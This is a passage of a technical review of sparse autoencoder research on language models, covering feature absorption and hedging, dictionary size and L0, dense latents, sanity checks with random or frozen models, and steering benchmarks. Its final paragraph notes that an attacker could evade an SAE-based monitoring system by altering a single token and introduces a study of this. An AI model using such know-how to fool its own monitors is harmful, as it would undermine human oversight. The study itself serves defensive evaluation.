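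Nesting protects a general latent only against specific latents outside its dictionary. If the latents for "starts with S" and "short" are both among the first 2,048, every reconstruction includes both, and the original incentive returns. The small inner dictionaries also encourage feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also assumes that nesting doesn't fully solve SAEs' problems, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

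### Penalising overlap

Absorption makes decoder directions overlap. In the worked example, p and c are perpendicular, but p and (p + c)/√2 have a cosine of 0.71. *OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty on such overlaps. At each training step, the method divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and finds the highest cosine between each latent's decoder direction and any other in its group. The penalty is the average of the squares of these cosines over all latents. Comparing latents only within groups, rather than across the whole dictionary, keeps the extra computation small.

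For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% compared with BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 20 of two models, again with an L0 of 70:

| Design | Gemma 2 2B: variance explained | Gemma 2 2B: absorption rate | Llama 3 8B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.784 | 0.371 | 0.704 | 0.490 |
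| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.769 | 0.148 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.722 | 0.022 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.762 | 0.070 |

Here the reductions compared with BatchTopK were 57% and 53%. OrtSAE lost less than one percentage point of explained variance, while Matryoshka lost three to five points but removed far more absorption. These rates come from SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues adapted the measure to include partial and shared absorption, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in *A is for Absorption*.

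The "short" latent suggests why a penalty on overlap leaves some absorption behind. Its cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, or 0.014 when squared, which adds very little to the penalty. But the overlap had a large effect on the model because the latent was so active. A much stronger penalty might catch more of these cases, but it would also push apart directions that overlap in the network itself because of superposition.

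### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In the worked example, absorption depends on a difference between the encoder and the decoder. The "starts with S" latent reads along p − c but writes along p. If the SAE has to use the same direction for both, the latent reads along p, which gives

p · p = 1 and p · (p + c) = 1

The latent receives the same value for "short" as for every other S word, so no bias or threshold can switch it off for "short" and leave it on for the rest.

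Tied weights work well in toy models. In one experiment with ten features in nine dimensions, an SAE with tied weights recovered every feature, even though one of them occurred only alongside another. The reconstruction was no longer perfect, because an encoder with tied weights can't use different directions from the decoder to cancel interference between overlapping features.

Those toy models had as many latents as features. Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than features, and tying the weights doesn't give the remaining features their own latents. The existing latents can then reduce the reconstruction error by including parts of correlated features, which is hedging again. Tied weights therefore prevent this form of absorption but don't ensure that each latent matches one feature.

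### Is there a right size for the dictionary?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that we should not expect latents to stop splitting once the dictionary is large enough. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

Their test of completeness, called stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing information. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent has to replace existing ones. On GPT-2 Small, latents tended to improve the reconstruction when their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Bussmann and colleagues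 report that when the dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger SAE are new in this sense. The others represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. A sparsity penalty favours combinations even when the features are independent. For example, an SAE can represent a blue square with one active latent if it has a "blue square" latent, but needs two if it has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

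Leask and colleagues looked for combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The original SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each direction. The meta-SAE broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into parts about science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. We would expect the last of these from absorption. Given the labels of such parts, a language model chose the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

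This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts they split into are atomic either. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also has its own dictionary size and limit on active latents, so the question of what size is right applies to it too.

SAEs also probably don't learn a unique set of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matches the latents of different SAEs and finds two distinct groups, those with a close counterpart in the other SAE and those with none. Many of the latents without a counterpart are readable, so any single SAE probably misses readable latents that another training run would produce.

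By contrast, in the embedding-model study by Peng and colleagues, about 70% of the latents in their SAEs of size 4,096 reappeared in all five larger ones. The two results are compatible because a larger SAE can keep most of a smaller one's latents while adding new ones and combinations.

Peng and colleagues count two decoder directions as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. This test also can't rule out absorption. In the worked example, the "starts with S" latent has the direction p whether or not it is active on "short", and the cosine between c and (p + c)/√2 is 0.71. The dictionary with absorption would therefore match the true one completely.

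Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, because a unit can be useful without being canonical (a fundamental unit of the network). For example, the general latent is enough to detect whether a text contains base64, but studying how a model handles digits in base64 requires the narrower one.

This reply works better for splitting than for absorption. If a general label and a specific one are both accurate, a reader can choose between them based on the task. But "starts with S" is an inaccurate label for a latent that is inactive on "short", whatever the task.

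## What goes wrong when the penalty does not fit the data?

Absorption can occur even when an SAE has a latent for every feature and reconstructs every input perfectly. In practice, SAEs also probably have far fewer latents than the network has features, researchers have to guess how many latents should be active at once, and some of the network's variables are neither rare nor single directions. Each of these mismatches changes what the latents represent, and researchers often can't detect the change from the reconstruction error.

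### Too few latents

Suppose a network has a general feature and a specific one that occurs only with it. Half the inputs contain only the general feature and have the activation vector (1, 0). The other half contain both and have the vector (1, 1). The SAE has a single latent and no constant vector b. We might want the latent to represent the general feature, with the decoder direction (1, 0), but training would lead to a direction of about (1, 0.62):

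| | Direction (1, 0) | Direction (1, 0.62) |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.72, 0.45) |
| Reconstruction of (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1.17, 0.72) |
| Average squared error | 0.50 | 0.19 |

No direction has a lower error than the mixed one. It reconstructs (1, 0) worse than the true direction does, but its improvement on (1, 1) outweighs that loss. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the name "feature hedging" for this mixing of correlated features.

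A sparsity penalty doesn't correct the mixing. The latent is active on both kinds of input whichever direction it has, so L0 is always 1. With an L1 penalty and λ = 1, the total loss after shrinkage is 1.05 for the mixed direction and 1.25 for the true one.

Chanin and colleagues trained one-latent SAEs on artificial activations to see which relationships between features cause hedging. The main feature occurred on 25% of inputs. When the other feature occurred on a fifth of those inputs and nowhere else, the latent contained about a quarter as much of it as of the main feature, close to the 0.24 given by the calculation behind the table. When the other feature sometimes occurred alone too, a strong enough L1 penalty kept it out of the latent, because a mixed latent would have been active on more inputs. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent took on a negative amount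 of the other feature, and a stronger penalty made no difference. An SAE with two latents recovered both features correctly when they were merely correlated.

Unlike absorption, hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. Someone who chooses a smaller dictionary to avoid absorption will therefore get more hedging.

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and trained it on another 250 million tokens. They gave the same extra training to a copy without the new latents. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay along the new latents' decoder directions, and subtracted the same measurement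 for 64 random directions.

On Gemma 2 2B, hedging was far more common in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, though some remained even at 65,536, the largest size tested. Random directions are a lenient comparison because new latents probably point where the activations vary most, and old latents may shift along those same directions for reasons other than hedging. The steep rise in small SAEs is therefore better evidence of hedging than the amount that remains in large ones.

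In one example that fits the theory well, the researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent came to respond to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets. Before the change, a label such as "the rel attribute" would have accurately described when that old latent was active, but the latent would also have added some of the "stylesheet" direction to the reconstruction each time.

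Chanin and colleagues reduced hedging in the small inner dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs by giving each inner dictionary's reconstruction error 0.75 times the weight of the next larger dictionary's. This did better than equal weights and an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks, but they don't expect one weighting to suit every latent.

### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE can also hedge when it has a latent for every feature but can't use enough of them at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five perpendicular features. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four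 features all picked up some of the first feature. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents picked up a negative amount of it.

The negative case may matter more in practice, because most subjects in ordinary text rarely occur together. For example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Steering with such a latent would push the language model towards French poetry and away from Harry Potter.

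In a larger experiment, an average input contained 11 of 50 features. An SAE trained with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent and had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary can represent only five of the features in an average input, while mixed latents also recover part of the other six. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

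Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as the papers that introduced Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all did. But if the L0 on the plot is below the true number of active features, a correct SAE would look worse than one whose latents mix features.

An L0 that is too high also mixes features, though less completely. With an L0 of 18 in the same experiment, many latents were still correct. The mixing may occur because a loose limit allows rotated axes. If an SAE can use two latents on inputs that contain only one feature, many pairs of directions reconstruct those inputs equally well. Starting with too high an L0 is also easier to correct than starting too low. An SAE that began training with an L0 of 20 recovered the correct features after the researchers lowered it to 11, but one that began with an L0 of 2 never fully recovered.

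Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the dictionary. Mixed latents contain some of the same features, which makes their decoder directions overlap. They measure this overlap as the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the true L0 of 11 in the 50-feature experiment. Using this measure requires training SAEs at a range of L0 values and comparing them.

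The researchers tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents. The average cosine rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. On more than 100 tasks, classifiers limited to a few latents also performed best near an L0 of 200. But at one layer of Gemma, the average cosine was almost flat over a wide range of L0. The researchers recommend the measure for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, not for finding an exact value.

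There may be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, as if the limit were too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0, perhaps because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. On the artificial data, JumpReLU SAEs ended up close to the correct L0 across a wide range of penalty strengths.

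Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took a quick look at Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, and report that an L0 below 100 is very common, even for large models. They conclude that most published SAEs have too low an L0. Karvonen and colleagues, however, recommend an L0 between 50 and 150, partly because readability scores were higher at low L0. Both findings could be correct, because a latent's label will look right if its strongest activations all come from one feature, even if the latent also contains small amounts of many others.

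The figure of 200 comes from two small models and one dictionary size, so it isn't a general target. In *A is for Absorption*, the first-letter latents worked best at an L0 between 25 and 100.

### A test with known features

*SynthSAEBench* combines these problems on a larger scale. Its artificial activations contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present on each input. Some features are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features.

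The researchers scored each SAE by treating each latent as a detector of the true feature closest to it. The best design, a Matryoshka SAE, had an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes averaged 0.974, so the information needed for better detection was present. Raising L0 reduced missed detections but increased false ones, and no L0 between 15 and 45 avoided both.

The benchmark also shows that good reconstruction can be misleading. A matching pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, taking whichever best fits what is still missing from the reconstruction. It reconstructed the activations better than any other design, but its latents were poor detectors. Packing the features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstructions further but made its latents match the true features less well. The more flexible encoder was apparently exploiting accidental overlaps between features.

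*SynthSAEBench* attributes these failures to the SAEs and their training, since every feature in the artificial data is a single direction. That is fair for the artificial data, but the experiment can't show whether real features are also single directions, because the researchers built that assumption in. They also had to guess how many features a network has and how strongly those features are correlated, so the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may differ in a language model.

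### Features that are active most of the time

Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and hard to label, may not be accidents of training, even though every sparsity penalty assumes that features are usually absent.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They took the dense latents of one SAE, removed their directions from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

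This points to the activations as the source. But dense latents may also lie along the directions where activations vary most, and the control did not remove equally important directions. The evidence about what individual dense latents do is more convincing:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, its paragraph or the whole text. A language model always needs this information, for example to predict a full stop, so there is no reason for it to be sparse.
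- Some influence how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, with little direct effect on which token it prefers.
- Some raise or lower the probability of a large set of tokens with the same first letter. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R.

Most of the densest latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, so a variable that takes both positive and negative values needs two latents, one for each sign. A reader who labels them separately will count a single variable in the network as two concepts.

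Other pairs have no fixed meaning. Latents 7541 and 2009 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with 11 such pairs, chosen because steering worked well on them, and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples each continuation resembled. It rated the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. If these latents mark whatever subject is current, no single label could be right for all texts, however well the SAE was trained.

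A stronger penalty on frequently active latents would make a code look tidier, but it might do so by leaving out variables that the model uses on almost every token.

### Features that are not single directions

Researchers have also found that language models arrange some concepts in a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and a sparse code has no good way to represent it as one thing. Suppose a feature can be any point on a circle of radius 1, with all points equally likely, and that the SAE can use only one latent at a time. If the latents' directions are evenly spaced, more of them give a better reconstruction:

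| Latents on the circle | Latents active at once | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.006 |

L0 stays at 1 throughout, so the penalty does not discourage splitting the circle into ever smaller arcs. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with these same numbers of latents on a circle and found that tiling it with more latents slightly lowered the loss. The paper warns that SAEs may do this instead of learning rarer features, because each latent used on the circle leaves one fewer for other features.

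Each arc may have an accurate label. If the circle represented the days of the week, one latent might respond to Tuesday and another to Wednesday. But a reader couldn't tell from a list of separate latents that the days form a cycle, with Sunday next to Monday.

With group or block sparsity, the designer divides the code into groups, each with several decoder directions, and the penalty limits the number of active groups rather than individual values. In its classic form, the penalty is λ times the sum of the groups' lengths. A group with values 3 and 4 has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. A group with values 5 and 0 has the same length, so the penalty doesn't favour one position within the group over another. An L1 penalty would add the absolute values instead, giving 7 for the first group and 5 for the second. A single group with two directions can reconstruct the whole circle exactly.

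The designer still has to choose the size of the groups. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lets only a fixed number of groups be active and adds a second penalty that removes dimensions a group doesn't need. The penalty acts on the singular values of each group's combined encoder and decoder, which measure how strongly the group passes on each direction. A group with four dimensions could then shrink to two when it represents a circle. Since this is in effect an L1 penalty on the singular values, we should expect it to shrink the useful ones somewhat too. The paper proves that a wide enough group can represent a multidimensional feature and that the best solution recovers the feature's subspace, but the proof covers only one feature at a time, with a single active group.

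*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that group sparsity recovers curved features as single units, but that features still split across several groups, even when nothing in the data is correlated. Combining groups of different sizes in one SAE also failed, because features settled into groups of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

Groups also change the reader's task. Rotating the axes inside a group doesn't change its length, so the individual values mean nothing by themselves, and the reader has to work out what each region of the group's space stands for. A label for the whole group may still be useful. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), which uses objects in images to guide the training of groups, shows a group that responds to baseball gloves in six different pictures. Its groups had the most coherent specific meanings of the four methods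 it compared, though with only 75 groups per model.

### Different seeds, different latents

An SAE's latents also depend on its random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same texts in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

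Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds shared only 42% of their 32,768 latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that adding more seeds would not reduce this share to zero.

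Shared latents had better automated interpretability scores on average, with clear exceptions. One latent without a counterpart responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.87, while the closest latent in the other SAE had a vague label that scored 0.56.

Larger dictionaries and a higher k made the SAEs' latents less repeatable, while longer training made them more repeatable. SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty had more repeatable latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, although L1 causes shrinkage and TopK gives better reconstructions.

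In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) try to make SAEs repeatable by design. They call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs lead to nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Sharing a dictionary does not guarantee the same codes. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), ignoring their lengths. The vector (2, 2.5) equals both 2 × (1, 0) + 2.5 × (0, 1) and 1 × (1, 0.5) + 2 × (0.5, 1). Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore each reconstruct the vector perfectly with two active latents, yet have no active latent in common.

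Nelson and colleagues make three changes to the TopK SAE. They let latents be negative, so one latent can replace an opposite pair. They add a penalty that pushes latents likely to be active together towards perpendicular directions. They also replace the one-step encoder with five steps, each correcting the code from the previous one. They prove that if the directions in use overlap little, the inputs are varied enough and the reconstruction error is close to zero, then separate runs must nearly agree. After the paper was accepted, they began checking the proof with Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, found that one assumption was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

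On artificial data, the version with all three changes was almost perfectly repeatable. This is a favourable test, because the artificial codes contained negative values that an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent with one latent each. The results on Pythia-160M, with 40 active latents per token, were less clear:

| Version | Squared error | Active latents in common, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | about 23 |
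| With negative values | 0.177 | about 31 |
| With negative values and the overlap penalty | 0.179 | about 28 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | about 22 |

The last column converts the paper's overlap scores into numbers of latents. Simply allowing negative values increased agreement the most, and the five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but lost the gain in agreement. On DINOv2, an image model, the overlap penalty did help, raising the number of shared latents from about 28 to 30. On real activations, no version improved both the error and the choice of active latents, although the paper presents its versions as having lower error and better stability. The version with all three changes did agree more closely than TopK on the latents' values for Pythia-160M, but not for DINOv2. The errors are also well above zero, so little about these SAEs follows from the proof.

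Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum", since two runs that produce different explanations of the same mechanism can't both be right. But agreement between runs doesn't guarantee that their explanation is correct. In the example with one latent and two features, every run would end at the same mixed direction, (1, 0.62).

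## Does a readable sparse code tell the truth about the model?

A label can describe a latent correctly even if the latent reflects nothing the network learned in training. To see how much evidence a good score provides, researchers run null tests, in which they apply the same method to something that can't contain what they are looking for. If the score stays high, a high score isn't good evidence in other cases either.

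### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before its first training step
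- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same randomised model, but with the trained vectors for each token put back
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that no word ever looks the same twice

The SAEs were TopK SAEs with k = 32. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored most of the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. The score is the probability that the judge ranks an activating example above an inactive one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

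On the largest model, the trained version and the three randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activations about as well as the trained model's. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider for the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer model. So the scores seem to distinguish trained models from random ones less well as models grow.

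Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that text is sparse to begin with, since any passage uses only a few of the many possible tokens, and a random network preserves this. Suppose an activation vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz. Multiplying it by any weight matrix M gives

Mx = (MD)z

The code z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed. The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with sparser codes than were required for the inputs. Even pure noise looked sparser after passing through the network. They leave open which explanation matters more.

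Some latents in randomised models detect a token regardless of its meaning. In one such model, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another was active on "Christian" in both "Christian leaders" and "Hans Christian Anderson". Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that is active on a single token and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

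The experiment shows that a high average score can't distinguish what a network has learned from what was already in the text. On the scale of Shi and colleagues, such a score supports only the lowest level of claim, that one can extract the information from the activations. The labels may still be true, since a random network carries the identity of each token forward and a label such as "the token Stark" may describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues also stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, even though the average score doesn't reveal them.

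### Known features that most designs miss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE that reconstructs well has found the right features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each input. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of latents and L0. For every feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it.

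| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the experiment with equally common features, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8, yet it explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, even though the classical guarantee for this many directions covers at most 5 active entries, not 20.

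In the other experiment, which is closer to real text, the most common features occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, although TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Nearly all the recovered features were common. We would expect this from the training objective, since missing a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs adds almost nothing to the average error.

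The activations contained no noise, so the true features with the right codes would have explained all of the variance, and 71% is a sign that a lot was missing. With a real network, nobody knows how much of the activations a correct dictionary would explain, so the same figure could be mistaken for a good result.

These results don't yet justify a general return to TopK. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its lead to the hard limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves training fewer alternative solutions. TopK also matched the true features best when they repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench*'s artificial data, where Matryoshka did worst at the lower of two k values. But in *SynthSAEBench*'s own comparison, a Matryoshka SAE detected features best, so the ranking evidently depends on the measure and the training details. On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues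 found no sign that TopK was special.

### SAEs with frozen parts

For real language models the true features are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, and prevented part of each handicapped SAE from learning:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
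- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a latent is active stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

If the usual tests detect learned features, the ordinary SAEs should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160:

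| Version | Variance explained | Readability | Finding a concept with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | not listed | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | about 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports that the handicapped SAEs match the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 for readability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the version with a soft-frozen decoder, and no single handicapped version did as well as the ordinary SAE on every measure.

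The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than it sounds. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f the direction of some feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two such directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The direction

0.8r + 0.6f

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6. A latent can therefore contribute a large part of any feature to the reconstruction, and its encoder is free to detect that feature exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. That is correct, but a latent doesn't need to be so close to be useful. In the spelling experiment of Chanin and colleagues, a cosine of 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to supply the word's first letter.

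Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The SAE then explained 0.69 of the variance and scored 0.68 on editing. An SAE with the same kind of random starting directions, but frozen, explained only 0.43 of the variance and scored 0.56 on editing. Letting the directions move even a little therefore accounts for much of the performance.

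The significance tests show the same divide. The researchers repeated their comparisons with three random seeds. On finding concepts and editing facts, the ordinary SAE was significantly better than the soft-frozen one in only 2 of 12 comparisons, but significantly better than the fully frozen versions in 39 of 48. With so few seeds, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

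Some of the tests have little room to show a difference. The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, ordinary SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, barely better than no edit at all. One frozen SAE for Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485.

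The test for finding concepts has a different weakness. It picks the best latent for each concept from a dictionary of more than 70,000. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The readability result matters most to people who rely on labels. The score depends only on the encoder, which can still learn when the decoder is soft-frozen, so we should expect the score to stay high. This confirms that a good label is no evidence about the decoder direction, and therefore no evidence about what the latent adds to the network's activations. The frozen encoder result is more surprising, because its latents respond to random mixtures of the activations, yet about 30% of them had labels that scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

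Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. After 5% of training, most decoder directions in one JumpReLU SAE had moved little, yet the SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end. But the experiments with different seeds suggest that many latents eventually move much further. If two training runs moved unrelated starting directions towards the same feature, and each stopped at a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, the two decoder directions would have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other, or somewhat more if they happened to start near the feature. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents in their Pythia SAEs matched across seeds with a cosine of at least 0.7, so those latents can't have stayed near their starting points, though the other 58% might have.

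Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train the three handicapped versions and report the gap on each test.

### Known tasks and unknown concepts

We can also test SAEs by comparing them with simpler tools on a practical task. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, does this for steering, and its main result is in its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". The benchmark prompts a language model to answer instructions either normally or with elements of a given concept. A supervised method can learn a direction for that concept from such examples, whereas steering with an SAE depends on the dictionary containing a suitable latent with a label that lets the user find it.

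Two other reports from 2025 were also discouraging. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues is a case study of probing for known concepts. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

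SAEs should struggle in such comparisons because an SAE computes its code from the activations. The code can't contain any information that the activations lack, and it usually contains less because reconstruction is imperfect. A classifier with enough labelled examples can find the relevant information in the raw activations. Latents could still help when examples are scarce, if one of them already matched the concept, but absorption and hedging make a close match less likely.

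*Position*, the 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, replies that these tests measure the wrong thing, because SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are good at revealing unknown ones. To train a probe, researchers must already know which concept they are looking for, whereas an SAE gives them a list of candidates without their having to specify any. Discovery also tolerates more errors. If a latent suggests a hypothesis that researchers then check by other means, it doesn't matter much that the latent misses some cases.

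The reply fits the evidence on steering and probing, but it depends on SAEs finding the concepts worth discovering. When Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, the SAEs recovered the common features and missed most of the rare ones. An unknown behaviour that concerns a safety researcher could easily be rare.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, defend SAEs on steering itself. They select and label latents with a supervised procedure, and report that SAEs then come close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. They call this a partial rebuttal, and it is partial because supervision gives up the advantage of not needing to know the concept beforehand. Still, the result suggests that dictionaries contain useful directions and that *AxBench* partly measured the difficulty of finding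 them. Wang and colleagues had similarly doubled their steering scores by choosing latents for their effect on the model's output.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tried the parts of their procedure that rely only on interpretability. The latents they selected this way caused the behaviour described in the latents' labels more than the researchers had expected. They found signs that a low L0 may not be crucial for this kind of steering, which conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues.

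### One changed token

A latent that is accurate on ordinary text may fail when someone tries to fool it. This matters if an SAE is part of a monitoring system, because a user who wants to avoid detection can choose the input. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an attacker could alter an SAE's latents by changing a single token.

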